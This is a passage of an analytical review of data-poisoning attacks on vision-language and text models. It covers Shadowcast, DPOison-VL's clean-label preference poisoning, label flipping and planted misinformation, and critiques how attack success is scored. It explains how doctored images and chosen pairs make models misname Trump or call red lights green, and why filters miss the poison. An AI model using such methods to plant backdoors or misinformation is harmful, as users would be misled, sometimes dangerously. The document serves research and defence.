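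Most adults know that hamburgers and fries are not health food, so few would believe either food answer. The junk-food task is better seen as showing that the method works, using a claim everyone can judge. The method would be dangerous with pictures about which users have no firm opinion, such as a rash, a mushroom or a food label in a foreign language.

### Contested claims, half-truths, praise and slant

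Xu and colleagues treat the claims in both of their tasks as plainly false, but many claims an attacker might want to spread are less clear-cut.

Suppose a photo shows a glass of red wine, and the assistant says that a glass a day protects the heart. Doctors have argued about this for decades, so the claim alone may not count as misinformation, but presenting the question as settled would still be false, and a good assistant would mention the disagreement. It seems reasonable to call the answer misinformation when the poisoned model presents one side as established fact and a clean copy doesn't. If both copies do, the poisoning is not the cause. The video-game task is closer to this second case than the junk-food task is, because the clean LLaVA-1.5 already described gaming as good for physical health for about half of the test images.

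Half-truths are more clearly inside the definition. In a well-documented example from Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 of them had been charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The posts had attached a real number to the wrong offence. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained copies of Qwen3.5, which they used as a text-only model, on these posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text. They then gave each copy 12 prompts, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing on the fires, and repeated the experiment three times.

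The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the misleading posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 answers came from those ten. The claim appeared in seven of the nine answers to requests for a public briefing. Across the three runs, the number of answers containing the claim ranged from 2 of 12 to 8 of 12.

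Tian and Rizoiu also varied the number and the wording separately. Models trained on the misleading wording still asserted arson arrests even when the posts gave the correct figure of 24. Some models also lost the inflated number but kept the story, so a tester who checked only whether a model repeated "183" would miss much of the damage. Someone could make a similar half-truth out of a photo, for example by captioning a burnt forest with a real statistic and a false cause. This would count as persuasive misinformation because the user would end up believing something false.

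Praise of a brand is harder to classify. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) wrote short texts that favour one company over a rival and mixed them into the training data of text-only models. In one of them, Citroën is better than Renault for rural driving because its cars are more stable and comfortable on uneven terrain, and "Rural drivers consistently prefer Citroen for this reason." If an assistant gave this answer about a photo of a Citroën, its claim that Citroën is the better brand would be an opinion, and a planted opinion is advertising rather than misinformation. But the answer would still be misinformation, because Graf and colleagues made up the factual claim about rural drivers for the experiment.

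A description of a protest can be slanted without containing a false statement. Suppose a photo shows several hundred people marching and one rubbish bin on fire at the edge, and the assistant describes a riot and dwells on the flames. The fire is in the picture, but whether the march was a riot depends on what happened outside the frame, which the user can't see. If the assistant falsely added that the marchers had attacked the police, the answer would be persuasive misinformation rather than just slanted. An attacker could plant slant too, but no single answer would be wrong, so a tester would have to measure it by comparing the poisoned copy with a clean one over many photos of protests.

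### Planting opinions and false beliefs in text-only models

Researchers had steered the content of text-only models before Shadowcast. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an attack by Shu and colleagues (2023) called AutoPoison. They added instruction-tuning examples that mentioned a chosen word, then checked whether the trained model brought it up in other tasks. A few poisoned examples were enough to manipulate the model. In virtual prompt injection, a related attack by Yan and colleagues, the poisoned model answers questions about a chosen topic as if each question came with a hidden instruction, such as one to describe a politician negatively. This attack is close to persuasive misinformation, because the model adapts its argument to each question.

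The clinical case study also describes PoisonGPT, whose makers edited an open model directly so that it spread misinformation, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This method does not require poisoned data, but the attacker has to persuade people to download the altered model.

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a review of threats to AI agents, describes a more recent experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a language model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The model became significantly more likely to produce harmful output, but its scores on the standard medical benchmarks stayed about the same, similar to Xu and colleagues' results on GQA and VizWiz.

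In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) planted false claims without arguing for them. They trained Qwen2.5 models further on texts about 52 simple facts, some of which made false claims, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal or that hockey players hit a ball. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of these texts were false, and 27–33% of the time when half were. The rate exceeded 55% only when at least 90% of the texts were false. In their abstract, they report a rate above 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which makes moderate poisoning look more effective than it was.

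These percentages can't be compared directly with Xu and colleagues' results for 100 poison samples among 3,500 clean ones, which look far more alarming. Churina and colleagues counted false texts as a share of all training texts about the same facts, so the true texts directly counteracted the false ones. Xu and colleagues' clean data consisted of general image descriptions, and probably few of them discussed whether hamburgers are healthy. Their poison samples had to override what the model had learned in earlier training, but hardly anything in the new data contradicted them.

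Later training can also undo much of the effect. Graf and colleagues trained small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, from scratch on data in which 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned text. They tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen brand than to the same sentence with the two brand names swapped. Clean models did so 52–55% of the time, and poisoned models 71–74%. After instruction tuning on clean data, the advantage over a clean model shrank to 7.4 percentage points for the smallest model, and to 0.9 and 2.6 points for the two largest. The test compares probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the models would have written an argument for the brand unprompted.

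Shadowcast has an advantage here because its poison enters during fine-tuning, and Xu and colleagues' experiments include no clean instruction tuning afterward. Further training on clean examples might weaken the attack in the same way.

A false claim that a model reliably repeats may not affect its other answers. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital 96–100% of the time. The models were also tested with a game, in which a model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule then picked one of eight city cards to fit its answers. The rule picked the false capital only 3–21% of the time, 2–14 percentage points more often than with models trained on the true statements.

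Xu and colleagues asked their models only direct questions about the picture, such as whether the food was healthy. If the capitals result carries over, a model that praises a hamburger when asked might still leave it out of a diet plan. The bushfire models, however, brought up arson in answers to prompts that never mentioned it. A story with causes and culprits may spread to other answers more easily than an isolated fact, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that.

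### What a reader of the training data can see

In all these text-only experiments, the training data states the false or biased claim in plain words. A reader of Graf and colleagues' samples would see an advertisement for Citroën, and a reader of the bushfire posts could check them against the police figures. Jian and Yang make the same point about preference training for language models. Earlier attackers swapped the labels on better and worse answers, corrupted rankings or added bad pairs, all of which a person inspecting the data could notice.

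A doctored image helps an attacker only if someone inspects the data. Pretraining data is far too large for people to read, and Churina and colleagues note that automatic filters look for spam and toxic language, not plausible false statements. Doctored images are therefore most useful in fine-tuning data, which developers check more carefully. A reviewer there sees a picture of a salad and a matching text that praises it.

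The disguise only works for a sentence that is true of one picture and becomes false when the model applies it to another. For example, "this meal is rich in vitamins" is true of a salad, and "this activity keeps children fit" is true of soccer. A claim that is false whatever the picture shows can't be hidden this way. To make an assistant argue that vaccines cause autism, an attacker would have to write that claim in the training data, where a reviewer could find it.

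## Planting the same falsehoods through preference data

Preference training usually comes after instruction tuning, and clean preference data can weaken poison planted earlier. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Alignment Illusion* with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model. They poisoned it during fine-tuning so that it drew Donald Trump when a prompt asked for a joker, and clean preference training then gradually reduced the effect. An attacker who expects this can poison the preference data instead.

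DPO is open to such an attack because it trains on preferences collected beforehand, as Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. The simplest method is to lie about which answer is better. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied this attack on a text-only model, with an annotator who sees a prompt and two answers and can change only the preference label. They calculated the minimum number of labels the annotator must flip to steer the model to a chosen behaviour. They also showed that existing flipping attacks can often get the same result with fewer flips, especially when the dataset is large compared with the number of features the scoring model uses. Many pairs then carry overlapping information, so the annotator can flip only the most useful ones.

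A flipped preference label is still a dirty label, because anyone who looks at a photo of Trump and finds "Biden" marked as the better answer can see that something is wrong. In DPOison-VL, Jian and Yang keep every label correct and alter only the pixels.

### A pair that a reviewer would approve

Jian and Yang used the model under attack to write the answers. They showed it photos of Biden and Trump, sampled 16 answers to "Who is this person?" for each photo, and kept the answers that named exactly one of the two men. Each poison pair has a photo of Biden, a chosen answer that the model wrote about a Biden photo, and a rejected answer that it wrote about a Trump photo.

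One chosen answer names Joe Biden and mentions his blue suit jacket and the two microphones in front of him. One rejected answer names Donald Trump, in a dark suit and a blue tie. A reviewer who compares such answers with a Biden photo will agree with the labels, since the rejected answer gives the wrong name and describes a different picture.

Jian and Yang used the model's own answers because earlier research had found that preference training on VLMs works better with them. This probably also makes the poisoned pairs harder to tell from the clean ones, because many of the clean pairs in their experiment came from the model in a similar way.

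With an unaltered photo, such a pair would only reinforce the correct answer of calling Biden "Biden." Altering the pixels has to make the same pair also train the model to call Trump "Biden."

### The preference margin

Jian and Yang define the attacker's aim on unaltered photos of Trump. For each photo they take a correct answer, which names Trump, and the attacker's answer, which names Biden. The preference margin T is the average difference between the model's scores for the two:

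T = (1/M) Σ [s(correct answer) − s(attacker's answer)]

The sum runs over all M photos. The score s is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives an answer, adjusted for length because a long answer would otherwise score lower just for containing more words. Unlike T, the quantity m in the DPO formula compares the model's probabilities for the two answers in a training pair with the reference copy's probabilities for them.

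An ordinary model has a positive margin because it assigns "Trump" a higher probability than "Biden" for photos of Trump. The attacker wants a negative margin, which means the model favors "Biden" on average, although it may still name Trump correctly in some photos.

### Choosing the pixels and the pairs

The attacker needs pixel changes that make the margin as low as possible after the developer has finished training. Finding them exactly would require repeating the whole training run for every small change to the pictures, which would take far too much computation. Jian and Yang therefore approximate the run with a single training step.

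A training step relies on a gradient, which is a list with one number per weight. Each number gives how fast some quantity rises when that weight increases. To reduce the training loss, the step moves the weights against the loss's gradient. Two gradients matter here. One, g_t, belongs to the preference margin on clean Trump photos, and the other, g_p, belongs to the DPO loss on the poison pairs. If they point the same way, a step that reduces the loss also reduces the margin. The attacker adjusts the pixels to make this measure of agreement as large as possible:

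⟨g_t, g_p⟩ / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The value is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. As in Shadowcast, no pixel may change by more than a small limit. Jian and Yang also add a penalty that favours smaller changes.

DPOison-VL searches for any faint change to a Biden photo that makes training on the photo move the model's weights in the direction the attacker wants. The changed photo doesn't need to have the encoder features of a Trump photo, as it does in Shadowcast. The weights include the language model's, so the attacker needs to know much more of the model than its encoder.

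Some doctored photos work better than others. In the Trump task, Jian and Yang made 1,195 candidate pairs from 277 photos of Biden. They gave each pair a preference displacement score, which estimates how far one training step on that pair would lower the margin. They then put the highest-scoring pairs into the training data, allowing several from the same photo. They prove that no other choice of the same number of pairs lowers the margin more, as long as the one-step estimate holds.

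They checked the estimate on a task in which the attacker wants the model to call red cars blue. After one real training step, the change in the margin closely matched the prediction. The highest-scoring pairs lowered the margin most, and the lowest-scoring pairs raised it.

### When the preference reverses

The one-step estimate becomes less accurate as the weights move over many training steps. Jian and Yang put an upper limit on this loss of accuracy and use it to derive a threshold, κ, for the average displacement score of all the training pairs, both clean and poisoned. If the average exceeds κ at the start of training, the margin is certain to be negative at the end. The threshold is higher when the starting model favours the correct answer more strongly and when the gradients change faster during training.

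Clean pairs normally don't reach the threshold alone, so the poison has to make up the difference. The condition on the poison rate ρ is

ρ > (κ − ψ_c) / (ψ_p − κ)

where ψ_c and ψ_p are the average displacement scores of the clean and the poison pairs. The poison pairs must also score above κ on average, or no number of them is enough. To take made-up numbers, suppose that κ is 1 and the clean pairs have no effect on the margin. Poison pairs with an average score of 51 then reverse the preference at any rate above 2%, while pairs with an average of 26 need more than 4%.

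The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its practical use is limited. Jian and Yang don't calculate κ for any real model. They acknowledge that their proof covers plain gradient descent, while they trained their models with AdamW, a more elaborate method. In the car task, the margin only approached zero after two passes through the data, yet the model still identified about two thirds of the held-out red cars as blue. The evidence that the attack works therefore comes from the experiments.

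### Results on people, cars and traffic lights

Jian and Yang attacked four open models, Qwen3-VL in sizes of 2 and 8 billion weights and InternVL3.5 in sizes of 1 and 8 billion. The attacker always had the exact weights from which preference training started. The clean training set had 12,283 pairs, of which 5,172 compared two descriptions of a picture. The other 7,111 asked whether some object was present, to discourage the model from inventing things.

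One of the three main tasks, the Trump task, used Xu and colleagues' photos. In the other two, the attacker wanted the model to call red cars blue and red traffic lights green, respectively. The InternVL models, which often decline to name people, were tested only on the car and light tasks in the main tests. Each task had 200 held-out pictures of the original concept and 200 of the destination concept, and a language model judged the answers.

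Jian and Yang compared several attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, the smaller Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of held-out pictures on which the model gave the attacker's answer, averaged over three runs. A poison rate of 2% is about 246 pairs.

| Training data | Trump called Biden (2% poison) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red light called green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs, no altered pixels | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
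| Random pixel changes | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Feature collision, as in Shadowcast | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| DPOison-VL, pairs picked at random | 74.2 | 59.5 | 91.8 |
| DPOison-VL, highest-scoring pairs | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98.0 |
| Openly flipped preferences | 83.8 | 64.0 | 98.5 |

The specific pixel changes account for nearly all of the effect, since random changes of the same maximum size had almost no effect. Picking the best pairs added another 6 to 7 percentage points.

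Openly flipping preferences, such as marking "Biden" as the better answer for a clean photo of Trump, worked slightly better than DPOison-VL on Trump and about equally well on traffic lights. Jian and Yang emphasise the car task, where DPOison-VL did better, but that lead depended on picking the best pairs. With randomly picked pairs, DPOison-VL trailed flipping on all three tasks. They don't mention selecting the flipped pairs in this way, or the method that Kusaka and colleagues developed to make each flip more effective. An attacker who didn't mind leaving visible errors could probably do better than the table suggests. Even so, it is striking that the attack with correct marks scored only four points lower on Trump.

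The error went in only one direction. After the attack, Qwen3-VL-2B still named Biden correctly in 86.0% of held-out photos of him, compared with 88.5% after clean training. Accuracy on blue cars rose from 90.0% to 97.8%. It rose almost as much when the pixel changes were random, so the poison pairs probably gave the model extra practice at recognising blue cars.

In a sample answer, the model originally identified the man in a photo of Trump as the 45th president and a businessman. After the attack, it called him Joe Biden, the 46th president and a "former vice president". The details all fit Biden, but, as with Shadowcast, the poison texts may have supplied them.

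Another sample answer described a red traffic light as green and added that "traffic may proceed". The attacker had aimed only to change the colour, but someone who couldn't see the light might act on the added advice.

Qwen3-VL-8B resisted the traffic-light attack better than the smaller 2B version but was more vulnerable on cars. Rewording the question about Trump changed the attack's success rate by at most 8.5 points when 5% of the data was poisoned. The attacks' effect lasted through five passes over the training data, though it faded somewhat for cars. The poison stayed in the training set throughout, so this doesn't show whether the effect would survive further training on clean data.

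### Junk food

Jian and Yang also tried Xu and colleagues' junk-food task, in which the poisoned model is meant to present hamburgers and fries as healthy. At a 2% poison rate, the attack succeeded on 97.0% of pictures with Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 48.5% with InternVL3.5-8B. At 5%, the success rates rose to 97.5%, 98.0% and 73.5%.

These results are harder to interpret than those for the main tasks because Jian and Yang don't report how often models trained without altered pixels called such food healthy. On the other tasks, models trained this way almost never gave the attacker's answer.

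The paper also contains no sample answers from the food task, so the result shows that preference data can plant the false claim, but not that the model then argues for it. The answers printed by Xu and colleagues are still better evidence of that.

### Would a developer notice?

Jian and Yang used four standard measures of how much the altered pictures differ from the originals, and had a language model check that each picture still showed the same thing. They report no test of whether people notice the changes. Duan and colleagues ran such a test for an attack on image generators that has the same limit on pixel changes and also relies on people preferring the doctored picture to a worse one. Three annotators judged each of 120 pairs. The majority preferred the doctored picture in 92% of pairs, and no annotator flagged more than 7.5% of the pairs as suspicious. The pictures were computer-generated,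 so photographs of a famous face might get more scrutiny.

Automatic defences gave mixed results. Randomly resizing or cropping the poisoned pictures before training left the Trump attack with a success rate of about 90% at a 3% poison rate. Compressing the pictures as JPEGs largely stopped the car attack, even at higher poison rates, but not the Trump attack.

Jian and Yang also tried three filters that use CLIP's features to look for unusual pictures. When each filter discarded the most suspicious 10% of the data, the best one caught 8.5% of the poison with one version of CLIP and 12.9% with another. Discarding pictures at random would have caught 10%.

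None of these filters checks whether the picture matches the answers. A scoring model that did might reject Shadowcast's pictures. But DPOison-VL's pictures don't have to resemble Trump to an encoder, so the model might well give higher scores to the answers marked as preferred.

### Feature collision outside instruction tuning

Feature collision, the technique behind Shadowcast, succeeded on over 95% of Trump photos when Xu and colleagues used it in instruction tuning. When Jian and Yang used it in preference training, its success rate was 12.5% on the same task and about 2% on cars and traffic lights.

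Jian and Yang suggest that the attack works poorly because answers in preference training carry finer distinctions of meaning than classification labels do. This doesn't explain the gap, since Xu and colleagues also used whole descriptions as poison texts.

The way DPO works suggests a different explanation. If a doctored Biden photo had exactly the features of a Trump photo, the pair would be equivalent in training to a Trump photo with "Biden" marked as better. That is a flipped pair, and flipped pairs succeeded 83.8% of the time. So either the doctored photos' features in Qwen3-VL's encoder didn't closely match those of Trump photos, or training changed the encoder enough to separate them. Jian and Yang don't report how close the features were or whether they trained the encoder.

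Feature collision can work against image generators trained with DPO. In one of Duan and colleagues' tasks, the attacker wanted a generator to draw strawberries whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. The doctored pictures looked like other fruit to a person but had the features of strawberries, and the attacker paired each with a worse picture so that annotators would choose the doctored one. At a 2% poisoning rate, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew strawberries for 96.88% of test prompts after DPO, compared with 6.25% for the clean model. Across six such goals and two generators, the attack's success rate with DPO ranged from 15.62% to 96.88%.

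This doesn't carry over directly to assistants. A generator learns to produce the doctored picture, so it learns the false features themselves, while an assistant receives the picture as input and has to learn to link its features to words. Still, feature collision can evidently work with DPO, and the evidence against it working in VLMs comes from one small model in one paper.

Jian and Yang describe DPOison-VL as the first clean preference poisoning attack on VLMs. That may be true for assistants, but Duan and colleagues had already combined honest preference labels with doctored images in an attack on image generators.

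### Without the exact weights

If a developer fine-tunes the public model on private data before preference training, the attacker no longer has the exact weights. Jian and Yang didn't test this, but they tested a harder case by training three other models on pictures made for Qwen3-VL-2B.

The success rate for Trump was 16.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 12.5% on InternVL3.5-8B and 20.5% on InternVL3.5-1B. For traffic lights it was 42.0%, 41.0% and 59.0%. With the same pairs but unaltered pictures, the rate never exceeded 0.5%, so the doctored pixels do affect models they weren't designed for. But the attack on Trump, which reached 79.8% on Qwen3-VL-2B, mostly failed on the other models. On a privately fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-VL-2B, the rate would probably fall somewhere in between, depending on how far the fine-tuning had moved the weights.

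All the results for DPOison-VL come from one paper by two researchers, who also built the competing attacks. The paper appeared in October 2026, and no replication or published critique seems to exist yet. The researchers used only one clean preference set, which contained general descriptions and questions about objects. Few of its pairs are likely to have included a photo of Trump with his correct name. If a developer's preference data included many photos of politicians, with the correct names marked as better, an attacker might need far more poison to change the model's answer.

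## How a successful attack is scored

The figures of over 95% for Shadowcast and 79.8% for DPOison-VL are attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of held-out pictures of the original concept for which the model's answer matches the destination concept. Researchers ask the poisoned model a question about each picture, mark every answer and take the average:

ASR = (1/n) Σ s(answer)

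Here n is the number of pictures, and s is 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise. The meaning of the percentage depends on the marking rule s. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attacks that make chatbots comply with harmful requests, distinguishes the true criterion of success from the judge that researchers use in its place. In the Trump task, the true criterion is roughly that a reader would take the answer to mean that the man pictured is Joe Biden. Both teams had to find a workable substitute for that reader's judgment.

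### A word rule for names

Xu and colleagues count an answer as a success if it mentions the destination concept, such as "Joe Biden", and doesn't mention the original one, such as "Donald Trump". Anyone can apply this rule and get the same result, and it suits the short, uniform answers that their poisoned models gave.

Jian and Yang gave each answer to a language model, GPT-6-luna, along with the question and the attacker's preferred answer. The model had to reply "yes" if the answer clearly gave the main person the name the attacker wanted, and "no" if it clearly gave another name. "Unclear" covered refusals, expressions of doubt and answers that mentioned the name only as background.

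The answers in this table are made up. The last column shows the label that Jian and Yang's instructions seem to require.

| Answer about a photo of Trump | Word rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| This is Joe Biden. | success | yes |
| This might be Joe Biden, but I'm not certain. | success | unclear |
| I don't identify people, so I can't say whether this is Joe Biden. | success | unclear |
| This is Joe Biden, who beat Donald Trump in 2020. | failure | yes |
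| This is the 46th president of the United States. | failure | yes |
| This is Donald Trump, who lost to Joe Biden in 2020. | failure | no |

The word rule can misclassify both failed and successful attacks. It counts a refusal that repeats Biden's name as a successful attack. It also counts an answer as a failed attack if the answer calls Trump "Biden" and adds a correct fact about the 2020 election. Hedged answers are harder to classify. A user who reads "this might be Joe Biden" has still received a false lead, so counting it as a success is arguably correct, though the deception is weaker than it would be with a flat statement.

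GPT-6-luna received no picture, so it had to identify the "main person" from the text alone. That is easy when one man fills the frame, but with a photo of the two men shaking hands, it had no way to check whether an answer matched the names to the right faces.

The choice of scoring method hardly changed Jian and Yang's results. They scored Qwen3-VL-2B's answers with the model judge, with a word rule that looked for the attacker's answer, and by reading them. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

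| Task | Model judge | Word rule | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump called Biden | 79.8 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Red car called blue | 66.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Red light called green | 98.0 | 97.0 | 95.5 |

The largest gap, 2.5 points on traffic lights, amounts to five pictures out of 200. But the human readers were Jian and Yang themselves, who knew which answer would count as a success. They also compare only totals, and two readers can both reach 79.5% while disagreeing about many individual answers, because their disagreements can cancel out. That is unlikely to have happened much here, because whether a text calls a man Joe Biden leaves little room for interpretation.

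### A model judge for claims

Searching for set words doesn't work for persuasive misinformation, because an answer such as "this meal is good for you" presents the food as healthy without using the words "healthy food". Xu and colleagues therefore gave GPT-3.5-turbo the question and the answer and asked whether the dialogue "mentions that the food is healthy" or, in the other task, that the activity is beneficial for physical health. The model could reply only yes or no.

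Some plausible answers fit neither option well. "The lettuce and tomato are healthy, but the fries are not" mentions healthy food, and "It's fine as an occasional treat" makes a weaker claim than the one the attacker planted. GPT-3.5-turbo had no "unclear" option, so it had to assign such answers to one of the two.

Another problem with the video-game task is that some answers counted as successes may not be false. If an answer says that gaming trains hand-eye coordination but doesn't replace exercise, a judge could reasonably decide that it mentions a physical benefit. *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticises a similar mismatch in research on harmful requests. An earlier study reported that an attack succeeded over 80% of the time on requests about political activities. The paper calls that conclusion misleading because the test requests did not properly represent the behaviour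 the company's policy prohibits.

### The check against human readers

To check whether GPT-3.5-turbo marked answers as people would, Xu and colleagues had 11 participants complete 18 surveys of 30 answers each. The surveys covered both persuasion tasks and three versions of LLaVA-1.5, trained with 0, 50 and 100 poison samples. For each version and task, three people read different random sets of 30 answers, for a total of 270 answers per task. The participants and GPT-3.5-turbo agreed on 99% of them, or all but about three per task.

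This is good evidence that the judge read the answers as people do. The participants were told not to look at the picture for this question, so they worked from the same text as GPT-3.5-turbo. Each person had a different set, so the survey doesn't show how often two people would have disagreed.

The participants also rated every answer from 1 to 5 for coherence (logical flow and consistency) and for relevance to the picture. Xu and colleagues report that the poisoned models' answers stayed coherent and largely relevant, though relevance fell slightly on the junk-food task. How far these ratings would reassure an attacker depends on the instructions the participants received.

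In the instructions' worked examples for coherence, a long answer praising a sandwich, fruit and nuts as healthy gets a 5 because "the reasoning is convincing". The accurate answer "No, hamburgers are not considered as healthy food" gets a 3 because it offers no further explanation. Answers therefore score higher for giving reasons, whether or not the reasons are good. Persuasive misinformation gives reasons for its claims, so a high coherence score was to be expected.

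For relevance, an answer earned a 5 if everything it mentioned was consistent with the picture and the question, even if it left out parts of the picture. Xu and colleagues told participants to ignore whether the answer was factually correct about the target claim. In their example, an answer that calls junk food healthy because it contains cucumber should score high if the picture shows cucumber.

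An answer that lists the lettuce and tomato in a hamburger but leaves out the bun, meat and fries can therefore get full marks for relevance. Only invented items lower the score, which probably explains why it fell for junk food, where the poisoned model sometimes added broccoli or fruit.

Xu and colleagues say their human evaluation shows the answers to be coherent and "subtly misleading users". The ratings support only the claim about coherence. The survey was titled "Evaluating Poisoned Multimodal Language Models" and every question displayed the attacker's target concept, so participants knew they were reading planted claims, and nobody asked whether they believed them. Measuring belief requires an experiment in which people don't know which answers are false.

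### When model judges go wrong

Since Shadowcast appeared, researchers have looked more closely at what happens when a language model does the marking. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show why the raw share of "yes" verdicts is usually biased. Let θ be the true share of successes, q₁ the probability that the judge recognises a real success, and q₀ the probability that it recognises a failure. The share of answers that the judge marks as successes is then, on average,

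p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The measured success rate includes both the real successes that the judge catches and the failures it mistakes for successes. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge accepts 30% of the answers it should reject and rejects 10% of those it should accept. The measured rate is therefore too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

Suppose someone used this judge on a poisoning attack. A clean model that never gave the attacker's answer would appear to give it 30% of the time, and a poisoned model that gave it 95% of the time would score 87%. The measured effect would be 57 points instead of 95. If the two error rates are known, solving the equation for θ recovers the true figure:

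θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Researchers estimate q₀ and q₁ by having people mark some of the same answers, which Xu and colleagues' survey could have provided.

Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction can go wrong when researchers compare two models. He measured judge quality by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge marking biology answers had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Using the same error rates to correct both models' scores could produce a confident result in favour of the worse model.

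A study of poisoning compares a clean model with a poisoned one, and the two write differently. The poisoned model may use the attacker's stock phrases, for example, which could make its answers easier or harder to score. This can't have mattered much for Xu and colleagues. Even if all three or so disagreements between the judge and people on a task came from one version of the model, the judge would still have agreed with people on about 97% of that version's 90 answers. Jian and Yang's junk-food results are less certain because their comparison with human readers covers only the naming and colour tasks.

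*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Earlier work had found that such judges agreed closely with people. But their performance often fell to near chance on answers from other models and under several attacks, and many attacks looked more successful than they were.

That result doesn't apply directly to poisoning. To save effort, the human labellers read only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample lacked easy cases such as plain refusals. Harm is also much harder to judge than whether a text says "Biden". For persuasion tasks, though, a judge that does well on one model's answers still needs checking on another's.

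Some attacks on chatbots generate many answers to one request and keep the one that looks most harmful. This inflates success rates because a judge has many chances to err in the attacker's favour. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore recommends stating whether a rate counts single answers or requests with at least one success. The problem is largely absent from the poisoning experiments. Jian and Yang had the model always choose its most probable next token, so it gave one fixed answer per picture.

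This choice makes the test less realistic. Assistants usually pick words with some randomness, so a user who asks twice may get two different names. An assistant might still answer "Biden" one time in five for a picture that Jian and Yang's test marks as a failed attack, and might sometimes answer "Trump" for one marked as a success.

### The base rate

The base rate is how often an unpoisoned model gives the answer the attacker wants. It was close to zero in Jian and Yang's naming and colour tasks, so the attack caused nearly all of the measured success in those tasks.

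The clean LLaVA-1.5 had a base rate of about 50% in the video-game task. Xu and colleagues describe this as a neutral starting position, but the clean answers they print are quite firmly negative, so the model seems to have taken different sides on different pictures.

The raw success rate includes the pictures for which the attacker had nothing to do. Suppose, for illustration, that a poisoned model calls gaming healthy for 90 pictures out of 100, and the clean model already did so for 50 of them. The poison changed the answer for 40 pictures. Since only 50 were left to change, it flipped 80% of them. With b for the base rate and p for the raw success rate, the share flipped is

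f = (p − b) / (1 − b) = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

This is the same formula as Lee and colleagues' correction for a judge that never misses a success (q₁ = 1) and mistakes a failure for a success with probability b (q₀ = 1 − b). In both cases, the formula removes the successes that would have appeared without any real effect.

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A user who asks the poisoned assistant has a 90% chance of getting the false claim. Poisoning raised that chance by 40 percentage points. The 80% figure measures how well the attack worked where the model initially disagreed, so it is the fairest number to compare with the Trump task.

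The formula assumes that poisoning never turns a "yes" into a "no". If it did so for five of the 50 pictures that the clean model called healthy, then 45 of the other 50 (90%) must have changed to "yes" for the total to reach 90. Researchers can avoid the assumption by showing both models the same pictures and counting the changes in each direction.

Jian and Yang's junk-food results can't be corrected in this way because they don't include a base rate. The rate is probably low, since the clean LLaVA-1.5 rejected the claim in the examples that Xu and colleagues print, but researchers have to measure it for each model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* similarly recommends that tests of attacks on chatbots include unmodified requests under the same settings as the attack.

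### What 200 pictures can show

Both teams used only 200 test pictures for each attack, so some of the result is luck in which pictures they happened to collect. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error,

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of the time the true rate lies within roughly two standard errors of the measured one. For 200 pictures, this gives a margin of about 3 points either way at a success rate of 95%, 5.5 points at 80% and 7 points at 50%. When a model gives the attacker's answer for none of the 200 pictures, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

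A margin of error of a few points can't explain a rise from 0% to 80%, but small differences are less certain. On the Trump task, openly flipped preferences beat DPOison-VL by four points, which is within the margin of error of either figure alone. Choosing the highest-scoring pairs instead of random ones gained between 5.6 and 7 points. A gain of that size would be doubtful on one task, but it appeared on all three.

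Jian and Yang averaged results over three training runs, and these results were often very close. On traffic lights, the standard deviation was 0.4 points. But all three runs used the same test pictures, so averaging reduces only the random variation from training.

Correcting for a base rate widens the margin of error. In the illustration above, the raw rate of 90% on 200 pictures has a margin of about 4 points. The corrected rate of 80% has a margin of about 8 points because it uses only the 100 pictures for which the clean model disagreed.

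These margins also hold only if the pictures represent the ones users will upload. Xu and colleagues collected theirs through Google's image search, then removed by hand any that were poor quality or off the subject. For junk food, they searched for "hamburger and fries" and "hamburger". The success rate therefore measures how the model answers about clear, well-chosen photos of hamburgers, not about pizza, doughnuts or blurry photos of half-eaten food.

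### Clean accuracy and general benchmarks

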